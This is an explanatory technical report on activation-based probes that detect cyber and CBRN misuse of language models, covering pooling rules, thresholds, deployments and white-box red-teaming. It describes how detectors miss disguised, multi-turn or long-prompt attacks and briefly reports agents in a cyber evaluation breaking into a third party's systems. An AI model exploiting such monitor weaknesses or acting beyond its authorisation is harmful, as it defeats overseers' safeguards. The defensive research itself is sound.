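# White-box red-teaming of activation-based detectors for LLM misuse

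## Misuse detectors that read activations, and who can test them

An activation-based misuse detector is a small classifier attached to a large language model. It reads the model's activations, which are numbers the model computes while processing a conversation, and raises an alarm when they resemble those produced by harmful conversations. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use such detectors, mainly against people who want a model's help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In white-box red-teaming, a tester with full access to the internals of both the model and the detector searches for harmful cases that the detector misses.

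### Tokens, layers, activations and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The model predicts the next token from the final list. An activation is the list for one token at one layer, so a model with dozens of layers computes dozens of activations for every token it reads or writes. The model's weights determine how each layer recalculates the list. These are billions of numbers that developers set in training and that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

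A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, a result would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Developers train models by using gradients to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Anyone who has both the model and the detector can likewise compute how the detector's score responds to a small change in any activation. They can therefore find where the detector is sensitive without sending it thousands of trial messages.

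Most detectors are probes, small classifiers trained on activations. The simplest, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score. The detector combines the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. The method relies on the assumption that a model has to work out what a request is about before it can answer usefully, and that the activations contain some trace of this.

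### Why refusals and text-reading classifiers are not enough

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for adding other safeguards, that current training methods do not make refusals robust enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates on a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%, still letting through about one in twelve. The prompts were deliberately hard, so we can infer little about ordinary traffic from these rates.

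A refusal is also part of the model's reply, so a prompt that tries to persuade the model to comply acts on the same computation that decides whether to refuse. A detector's verdict goes to the software that serves the model, which can stop the reply whatever the model was about to write. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. A detector that reads activations can't be completely separate, because its input comes from the model under attack. A prompt that changes how the model represents a request also changes that input.

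The other option is a second language model that reads the conversation as text and classifies it. This works, and the same classifier can be used with different models, whereas OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. However, Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Anthropic's first system of text-reading classifiers used much smaller models and still added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite this increase in *Constitutional Classifiers++* as one reason the system was hard to deploy.

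### The cost arithmetic

A probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activations in order to write its reply. The only new work is the probe's own multiplying and adding. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. In their account it has 46 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A linear probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per number:

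2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

That is about 377,000 operations per token. For comparison they take a small separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B, with about 4 billion weights. It too needs roughly two operations per weight, which gives 8 billion operations per token. (The estimate leaves out a term that grows with the length of the conversation, so if anything it flatters the separate classifier.)

The separate classifier thus uses about 21,000 times as much compute as the probe. The gap would still be large if the monitored model had twice as many layers and twice the width. The probe would then need about 1.5 million operations per token, and the classifier would use more than 5,000 times as much compute.

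The sum leaves out the cost of dealing with alarms. If a developer uses a probe to screen all traffic and pass doubtful cases to a detector that needs more compute, an arrangement called a cascade, the developer pays for the second stage as well. Anthropic's production system works this way. Cunningham and colleagues put its computing overhead at 3.5% of what the company's previous generation of classifiers needed, and that of a single text-reading classifier run on every exchange at 150%. Nearly all of the cascade's overhead comes from the second stage, so the saving depends on how rarely the probe passes an exchange on.

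### What counts as misuse, and two ways to be wrong

Developers aim these detectors at a short list of severe harms. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, a potentially catastrophic weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached the lower level, as a precaution, but not the higher.

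Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two worries about cyber attacks. Unskilled groups could attack poorly defended targets at a much larger scale than before, and states with few resources could operate at the level of the best-equipped ones.

Cyber is the harder domain for a detector. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their study partly because harmful cyber prompts closely resemble valuable defensive work, and somewhat resemble everyday programming. Companies also set different policies on what counts as misuse. Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it is more useful to attackers. OpenAI reserves large-scale automated vulnerability research for users it has vetted. The same conversation can therefore count as misuse at one company but be allowed at another, so their detectors'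 error rates may not measure the same thing.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that set off an alarm, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful conversations that don't. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 harmless conversations and 50 harmful ones, and it raises an alarm on 2 of the harmless conversations and 40 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%, and its false negative rate is 10 in 50, or 20%. Raising the detector's threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

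Because misuse is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches harmful conversations. Suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. In a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, it catches 80 and raises about 2,000 false alarms, or 25 for every real catch. Developers therefore fix the false positive rate at a very low level and then measure how much misuse the detector still catches. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using a weighted sum of errors that gives the most weight to false alarms on unrelated, harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers at thresholds at which 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, would be refused.

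### Who uses them

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise cyber misuse in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the results informed the deployment of misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The probes in the study read only the user's input, so they can flag a request before the model answers but cannot examine the answer.

Anthropic's probe for CBRN misuse monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. It sends suspicious exchanges to a text-reading classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. Cunningham and colleagues measured the system for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real traffic without deciding what users get. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the probe alone had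 decided, roughly one exchange in eighteen would have ended in a refusal, which is too many for any commercial service. A first stage can flag this much traffic because its flags only trigger a second check.

In February 2026 Anthropic added "efficient probes for faster detection" to its safeguards against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that it might start blocking malicious traffic in real time. For Opus 5, released in July, it lists "real-time classifier guards" among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, which could mean either probes or classifiers that read text. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, describes the cyber safeguards of Opus 5 as a probe on all traffic, backed by a language-model classifier. That would match the Sonnet 4.5 design, but NeuralTrust's description is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own.

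OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers in July 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra. In higher-risk uses, they run during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to compare conversations with its written policy, checks the content. The system then blocks the reply or lets it continue. Activation classifiers also work alongside older text-based classifiers to help identify conversations that involve biology or cybersecurity. Luna, the smallest model in the family, has only the text-based classifiers.

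### Watching users and watching agents

In all these cases the suspect is a person, but OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor its own models. It distinguishes between severe cyber harm caused by a malicious person using the model and harm caused by the model itself taking actions that nobody authorised. The second kind can happen inside the company, before the model has any users. OpenAI tightened its controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into a third party's systems.

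OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the resulting set-up. Activation classifiers run at every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Given how little computing a linear probe needs, that figure suggests that almost all of the overhead comes from the investigators rather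 than the classifiers.

The two kinds of monitoring have since begun to overlap. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model that involves tools, so a customer's session may now be checked for both misuse by the customer and misaligned behaviour by the model. These remain different problems for a tester. A malicious user chooses the text but cannot directly control the activations. With an agent, the computation that produces the activations is itself under suspicion, so a detector's good record against malicious users is weak evidence that it would catch a misaligned agent.

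### Who can see inside

Nearly everyone who might want to misuse a commercial model has black-box access, which means they can only send text and see a reply or a refusal.

Outside testers often get partial access. Before the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a special connection that showed them the safety reasoner's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and the classifiers' labels in real time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the same information plus the exact wording of the policy, which OpenAI calls "grey box" access. OpenAI does not list weights, activations or gradients among the things it shared. Anthropic had the same institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.6, but its account describes what the tests covered and not the level of access.

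The developer of a commercial service decides which outsiders get white-box access to its model. With an open-weight model such as Gemma 3, anyone can download the weights, read the activations, compute gradients, train a detector and attack it. This makes open-weight models useful for testing detectors, but detectors are a poor safeguard on them because whoever runs the model can leave the detector out. Someone who steals a commercial model's weights can do the same.

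The people with a reason to mount a white-box attack therefore lack the access it requires, which mostly belongs to people with no such reason. This raises the question of why anyone should test detectors this way.

Testers are given extra access mainly because a failed black-box attack is hard to interpret. The detector may be strong, or the tester may have run out of time. Cunningham and colleagues faced this problem with an earlier version of their system. Participants in a bounty programme found five attacks that each worked on more than five of the eight test questions, but none that drew answers to all eight in the detail an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the programme with automated tools did achieve this, with substantial effort. Extra access also partly makes up for a defender having only a few weeks to test, when a real service faces many attackers for as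 long as it runs. OpenAI says the added visibility let its testers go after likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would have allowed. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse (single prompting strategies that get past safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain) in every round up to the launch, often within hours. It is unclear how much of that speed came from the grey-box access, because OpenAI gives no result for the same testers without it, and because the attacks were on the whole set of safeguards, not just the activation classifiers.

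White-box testing also has an advantage specific to detectors that read activations. It can measure the margin, which is the smallest change in activations that would move a detected case across the threshold. A black-box test returns little more than a yes or no, so testers can't tell a detector that barely catches every test case from one that catches them all by a wide margin.

White-box access may make the test too harsh. A tester who can edit activations directly can create activations that no text input would produce, and a detector that fails on those may still be reliable against people who can only type prompts.

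## How a detector turns activations into an alarm

A detector's developer has to choose which layers the detector reads, how it combines the token scores into one number, and where to set the threshold. Combining the scores has caused the most difficulty, because a harmful request can be a tiny part of a very long prompt.

### Choosing the layer

Developers mostly find the right layer by trial and error. Kramár and colleagues read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried two layers in each of four open-weight models and kept the one that did better on data they had set aside. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) compared four ranges of layers in Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and got their best results from layers 13 to 26, in the middle and later parts of the model. They suggest these layers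 hold more abstract information about meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the choice by reading every layer. They join a token's activations from all layers into one long list, and the probe has a separate weight for each number in it. Kramár and colleagues, who used a single layer, could save the activations to disk once and train many probes on the same files. With all layers, the files are so large that Cunningham and colleagues found it quicker to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of storage.

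### Scoring a token

Write x_t for the activation of token number t. A linear probe's score for that token is

s_t = w · x_t + b

where w is the list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (0.5, −2, 1), the weights were (2, −1, 0.5) and b was −1. The score would be 1 + 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5.

A standard formula turns the score into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

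p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2.5 gives 92% and a score of −1 gives 27%. The developer trains the probe on labelled examples by adjusting w and b to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. The penalty is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake is penalized far more heavily than a marginal one.

Labels usually apply to the whole prompt or conversation, not to individual tokens. Training sets can be small. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting weights and kept the copy that did best on separate validation data.

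Several of the probes first pass each activation x_t through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, then score its output, a shorter list of numbers y_t. These probes are not linear, so they can respond to combinations of numbers in the activation that a weighted sum would miss.

### Pooling many scores into one

The simplest rule takes the mean of all n token scores:

f = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

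For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. A developer can therefore train on one average activation per prompt, however long the prompt is. But harmless tokens count as much as harmful ones, so a long harmless passage can hide a short harmful one.

Anthropic researchers addressed this in 2025 with a probe that uses an exponential moving average (EMA). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained it like a mean probe but ran it differently. The probe keeps a running average that it updates at each token, and its final score is the highest value the average reaches:

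E_t = α × s_t + (1 − α) × E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0

f = the largest E_t

The weight α sets how quickly earlier tokens lose influence on the average. At 0.5, the value that worked best in their early experiments, the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. They averaged the tokens' probabilities, whereas Kramár and colleagues applied the same formula to raw scores.

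The change made a large difference even though the probe's weights stayed the same. On prompts seeking information about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest text-reading classifier in that study, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's compute, while the EMA probe did better than a classifier that needed about 2%. However, the red-teamers who wrote some of the test prompts were attacking other classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well either probe would withstand a direct attack.

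An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has one or more heads, each with two learned lists of weights. The first, q, determines how much a token counts, and the second, v, determines what the token contributes:

f = the sum over heads of [ Σ e^(q · y_t) × (v · y_t) ] / [ Σ e^(q · y_t) ]

Both sums in the brackets run over all tokens, and a token with a high q · y_t can outweigh hundreds of others. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can run while text is still arriving with constant work per token, even though each new token changes every token's share of the total. For each head, the probe keeps only the top sum and the bottom sum and adds the new token's terms to both.

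Kramár and colleagues' own design, MultiMax, drops the averaging. Each head takes its single highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

f = the sum over heads of the largest v · y_t

No amount of harmless text can dilute a maximum. However, one odd token is enough to set it off.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. The probe averages the scores in every stretch of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. With w = 10:

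R_t = (s_(t−9) + … + s_t) / 10

f = the largest R_t

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments computes a weighted average of the values v · y_t within each stretch of ten tokens, using the attention weights e^(q · y_t). It then takes the highest of these averages.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and reached a design close to MultiMax early on. The final design takes the highest and lowest values that each learned feature reaches in the prompt and combines them in a weighted sum. Because the search partly rewarded accuracy on long prompts, its result is some evidence that using extreme values works better than averaging on those prompts.

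### The same scores under different rules

Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which 20 consecutive tokens score +6 and the other 980 score −1. The threshold is 0. The mean is

(20 × 6 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.86

so a mean probe raises no alarm. The highest 10-token rolling mean is +6, because ten of the harmful tokens fill a whole stretch, and that detector raises an alarm.

A harmless prompt of the same length might have one token that scores +6 while all the others score −1. The highest-scoring 10-token stretch then averages (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3, which raises no alarm. Unless the +6 token comes right at the start, a moving average with weight 0.5 has settled at −1 by the time it reaches that token. It then jumps to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 and raises a false alarm.

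The table also includes an attention probe and MultiMax, each with one head. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the attention probe computes each token's weight from its score.

| Pooling rule | 20 harmful tokens in 1,000 | One odd token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.86 | −0.99 |
| Moving average, weight 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Attention | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| MultiMax | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | 6.0 | −0.3 |

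Only the rolling mean gets both prompts right, but its advantage is smaller than the table suggests. Two odd tokens within the same ten would raise the rolling mean to +0.4 and cause a false alarm. The moving average does badly here mainly because of its weight. With a weight of 0.1, it would peak at 5.1 on the harmful prompt and −0.3 on the harmless one, much like the rolling mean. The attention-weighted rolling mean that Kramár and colleagues selected would lose its protection if the attention weights followed the scores, because the odd token would dominate its stretch and raise the average to about 5.9. That probe can ignore a lone odd token only if it has learned in training to give such tokens little weight.

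If the same 20 harmful tokens sat in a prompt of a million tokens, the attention probe's score would fall from 5.7 to −0.85, because the hundreds of thousands of small weights would together exceed the 20 large ones. The long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests average more than 900,000 tokens, and their attention probe missed most harmful requests in these prompts unless they trained it on long prompts too, which raised the cost of training 22-fold.

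MultiMax has the opposite problem. If one token in 100,000 in harmless text gets a stray high score, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1% chance of containing such a token, while a 900,000-token prompt almost certainly contains several. Some of the MultiMax probes in the study raised alarms on a large share of long harmless prompts.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0 is convenient for arithmetic, but developers choose theirs from data. Kramár and colleagues try possible thresholds on validation data and keep the one with the lowest weighted error:

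weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The weights depend on the kind of error:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic unrelated to cybersecurity
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks

According to their list of datasets, the validation data contain only ordinary traffic and short attack prompts. The weight of 2 therefore affects how they score finished detectors, but not where they set the threshold.

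Suppose one threshold gives false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 15% of attacks, while a lower one gives false alarms on 1% and misses 10%. The first has a weighted error of (50 × 0.2 + 5 × 15) / 55 = 1.5%, and the second has (50 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 55 = 1.8%. The rule selects the first, even though it misses 50% more attacks. To justify one more false alarm per hundred ordinary prompts, a lower threshold has to catch at least ten more attacks per hundred.

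The rule therefore gives people who do legitimate security work much less protection from false alarms than people who use the model for something unrelated to security. In the overall score, a false alarm on a legitimate security question counts one twenty-fifth as much as a false alarm on an unrelated question. Kramár and colleagues accept this openly because they consider it tolerable to flag legitimate security questions occasionally.

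It is less clear whether the rule is lenient towards attackers, because its weights apply to rates and misuse is rare. With 100 harmful conversations in a million, as in the earlier example, ten percentage points on the miss rate are 10 missed attacks, while one percentage point on the false-alarm rate is about 10,000 false alarms. The rule weights these equally, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

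Choosing the weights is a judgement, and changing them changes the detector substantially. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, their rolling-mean attention design gave false alarms on 0.21% of ordinary short prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. They report that they raised the weight to 5 because the first weighting let through too many attacks. With the new weight, the false-alarm rate was 0.7% and the miss rate was 8.6%.

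Anthropic uses a simpler method, which fixes the share of WildChat conversations that a classifier may refuse. This makes classifiers easy to compare, since each is allowed the same rate of false alarms, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how many false alarms a missed attack is worth.

### Judging a reply while the model writes it

So far, the detector has had access to the whole prompt. Anthropic's probe also has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, so that the system can stop the reply partway. This makes training harder because each label applies to the finished exchange. If an exchange becomes harmful only in its fifth paragraph, the first four paragraphs are also labeled harmful.

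Cunningham and colleagues make two changes to ordinary probe training. The first is to average each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16

Averaging matters because a single alarm can end the reply. Without it, one stray score, like that of the odd token in the worked example, would be enough to block a harmless answer. With it, an alarm requires consistent signs of harm over a run of tokens. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead, because this requires storing only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

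The second change is to the loss. Ordinary training would penalise the probe equally at every position in the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues give each position a weight that grows with the probe's own confidence that the exchange is harmful:

weight_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_k), where the sum runs over all positions k

loss = Σ weight_t × (cross-entropy loss at position t)

Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Nothing in that paragraph distinguishes the two replies, so an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout it, even though the paragraph is harmless. With the new weights, positions with low scores hardly count towards the loss, so the probe can give the paragraph a low score and raise the score only when the instructions begin.

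Suppose a harmful reply has 100 positions, and the probe correctly scores the first 80, which are harmless, at −4 and the last 20, which are harmful, at +4. The ordinary average loss would still be about 3.2, nearly all of it from the first 80 positions, because they are labeled "harmful" like the rest of the reply. The weighted loss would be about 0.02.

For a harmless reply, the same weights penalise false alarms heavily. If 90 positions score −4 and 10 score +4, the ordinary loss is about 0.4 and the weighted loss about 4.0. The heavier penalty is appropriate because even a brief alarm would cut off the rest of the answer. Weighting positions by the absolute value of the score would not work, because it would penalise the probe for being confident, and right, that the opening of a harmful reply is harmless.

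Cunningham and colleagues compared these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get CBRN information. None of these red-teamers had contributed attempts to the training data. The probe read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, and every classifier had the usual WildChat threshold of 0.1%. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the classifier raised no alarm while the model wrote it.

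The probe with neither change had the highest attack success rate. Either change alone lowered the rate, and both together lowered it further. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Another probe was trained on the highest probability it had reached so far, which resembles how the system works in deployment. With this method, only the highest-scoring position affects the weights, which can make training difficult. This probe did worse than the one trained with the weighted loss, as did a variant that switched to the maximum gradually.

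About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read activations from all layers, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. This may be because different layers hold different evidence of harm, but an all-layer probe also has far more trainable weights, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Kramár and colleagues list not comparing against all-layer probes as a limitation of their study.

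The best probe outperformed the smaller of Anthropic's two text-reading classifiers and did almost as well as the larger one, which is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged harmless scientific questions more often, however. The 1.4% figure comes from prompts written against other safeguards, so none of the red-teamers was adapting to this probe. Cunningham and colleagues note that the true rate may be higher, because an alarm in the last sentence of a harmful reply counted as a successful defence, even though the user might have read most of the reply by then.

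The probe and the text-reading classifiers tend to make different mistakes, and a combination of the two did better than either alone. In the production system, when the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is +2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's negative score slightly outweighs the probe's positive one.

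### GAVEL: rules over small elements of behaviour

The detectors above learn "harmful" as a single category from examples. When one raises an alarm, the developer gets a score but no explanation, and changing the policy requires the developer to collect new examples and retrain the detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues propose detecting narrower categories and combining them with written rules, as security companies do in malware scanners.

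They define 23 "cognitive elements". Some are things the model does, such as threatening someone or building trust. Others are instructions it gives a person, such as to click on something or send money, and a third kind are topics, such as taxation. For each element, they had GPT-4.1 write 300 short examples, then asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This gave clearer signals than having the model read the examples. They use the output of the model's attention step (the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens). With this output, the detector caught 95.5% of cases on average, against 82.3% with the output of the layer's other main step.

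A small neural network reads these activations in segments of five tokens and gives a probability for each element. Several elements can be present at once. The system notes which ones have appeared in a window, usually the whole conversation, and checks the result against rules such as these:

phishing = create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

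tax scam = threaten AND taxation

A conversation about taxes without threats doesn't trigger the second rule. For developers who want an adjustable threshold, Rozenfeld and colleagues also give each such rule a graded score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the k elements it requires:

S = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k)^(1/k)

Because the score is a geometric mean, one missing element is enough to bring it down. If taxation has a probability of 0.95 and threats 0.02, the score is 0.14, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.49.

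GAVEL was tested on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, using 100 harmful conversations and 500 similar but harmless ones for each. On average, its false positive rate was close to zero and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless conversations) was 96%. The most useful comparison is with a classifier that reads activations from the same model but learns each kind of misuse as a whole, which had a balanced accuracy of 92% and a false positive rate of 7%, rising to 35% for phishing. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time the model took per token.

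These results support the idea that smaller elements help to separate misuse from similar harmless conversations, but they are much weaker evidence that GAVEL is ready for use. GPT-4.1 generated both the training examples and the test conversations, so the two may resemble each other more than either resembles real traffic. In the main results, the false positive rate is zero for both racist content and online-shopping scams, but in a separate comparison in the same paper, the rates are 9% and 14%. On 1,000 everyday conversations from two public collections, the false positive rate was 0.8% for one collection and 8.8% for the other. Anthropic, by comparison, lets its classifiers refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

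The rules may be part of the reason. A newsletter that asks readers to click on a link satisfies the phishing rule as written. When the window is the whole conversation, unrelated elements can also satisfy a rule together. A user could ask for a poem and, an hour later, for help with a password, and the system would combine the two. But GAVEL lets a developer see which elements and tokens caused such an alarm and rewrite the rule without retraining anything. Companies with different policies could also use the same detector with different rules.

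Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that choosing elements of the right size is hard, since very narrow ones need long rules and very broad ones bring back the false alarms. They also leave open how well GAVEL would resist attacks aimed at the elements.

### Polynomial probes: more computation for unclear cases

A weighted sum can't represent some simple patterns. Suppose two numbers in an activation can each be +1 or −1, and a prompt is harmful when they have the same sign. No choice of two weights and a threshold separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The product of the two numbers separates them, because it is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't.

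Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe with products like this. Their probe starts from the average activation of the prompt, z, and its score is a polynomial:

P(z) = w_0 + w · z + (second-order term) + … + (fifth-order term)

The first two parts are an ordinary linear probe. The second-order term covers products of two numbers in the activation, the third-order term products of three, and so on. A separate weight for each product would be impractical, since an activation of 4,096 numbers has over 8 million different pairs. They instead build the term of order k from 64 weighted sums of the activation, each raised to the power k:

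term k = Σ λ_r × (u_r · z)^k, for r from 1 to 64

where the lists u_r and the constants λ_r are learned separately for each order.

The terms are trained one at a time. The linear probe is fitted first, then frozen while the second-order term is fitted to improve on it, and so on up to the fifth. As a result, the probe works as a classifier even if it stops after an early term. When all the terms were trained together, the shortened versions were unreliable.

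The probe can therefore stop early on clear cases. After each term, it converts the score so far into a probability that the prompt is harmful. It stops if this is close enough to 0 or 1, and otherwise computes the next term. Suppose it continues for any probability between 20% and 80%. A prompt with a linear score of 3 has a probability of 95%, so the probe stops after the linear term and classifies the prompt as harmful. A prompt with a linear score of 0.5 has a probability of 62%, so the probe computes the second-order term. If that term adds −2, the score falls to −1.5 and the probability to 18%, so the probe stops and classifies the prompt as harmless.

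Oldfield and colleagues tested this on WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to mislead safeguards. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector catches most harmful prompts and most of its alarms are correct. The full polynomial scored higher than the linear probe on all four models, but the gains were small, ranging from 0.04 points on a Qwen model to 1.35 on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The version that stopped early often did about as well as the full polynomial and used only slightly more computation on average than a linear probe. Accuracy sometimes fell as the probe computed more terms.

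The saving in computation is also small in absolute terms. Each higher-order term takes roughly 64 times as many multiplications as the linear part, so all five orders together take about 257 times as many. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that is about 2 million operations, done once per prompt because the probe works on the average activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a small text-reading classifier needs 8 billion operations for every token. A developer could run the full polynomial on all traffic with little added computation, so the stronger reason to use it is the extra accuracy, where there is any.

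Averaging the activations also dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. In the 1,000-token example, 98% of the average comes from harmless tokens, and the higher-order terms are computed only from that average. WildGuardMix tests how well a detector recognises disguised requests, but not how well it finds a short one in a very long document.

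## How accurate detectors are before a white-box test

To interpret a white-box test, we need to know how often the detector fails when nobody uses its internals against it. If a detector already misses a quarter of one kind of attack, a tester who gets a few more past it has shown little about what white-box access adds. Published error rates vary so much with the kind of prompt that a single accuracy figure is of very little use to a developer.

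### Errors by kind of prompt

The most detailed public figures are for Google's cyber-misuse probes. Kramár and colleagues tested them on five sets of harmful prompts and four of harmless ones. The training, validation and test data share no prompts, and the test sets also contain different kinds of prompts from the validation sets, which were used to set the thresholds. For example, the ordinary traffic in the validation data contains no coding requests, while the ordinary short prompts in the test data are all about coding. Long prompts, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks appear only in the test data.

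The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with enough public code to nearly fill the model's context window. They made the rewritten attacks by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reword each short attack prompt to disguise it. Rewording can make a harmful request harmless, so an automatic grader checked that the model's reply was still harmful.

The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified each prompt from its text. The two linear probes differ in how they pool token scores.

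| Test set | Linear probe, mean | Linear probe, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False negatives** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
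| **False positives** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |

The mean-pooled probe caught only a handful of the attacks in long prompts, though its 0.5% false positive rate on harmless long prompts would look good on its own. The moving-average probe missed fewer multi-turn and rewritten attacks than either the selected probe or Flash, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

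The selected probe avoids both extremes but is weak on multi-turn and rewritten attacks, missing about twice as many of each as Flash did. It did better than Flash on long prompts and known jailbreaks, and it flagged fewer than half as many harmless security questions. Its weighted error, the measure Kramár and colleagues use to compare detectors, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 6.18% for the mean-pooled probe. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

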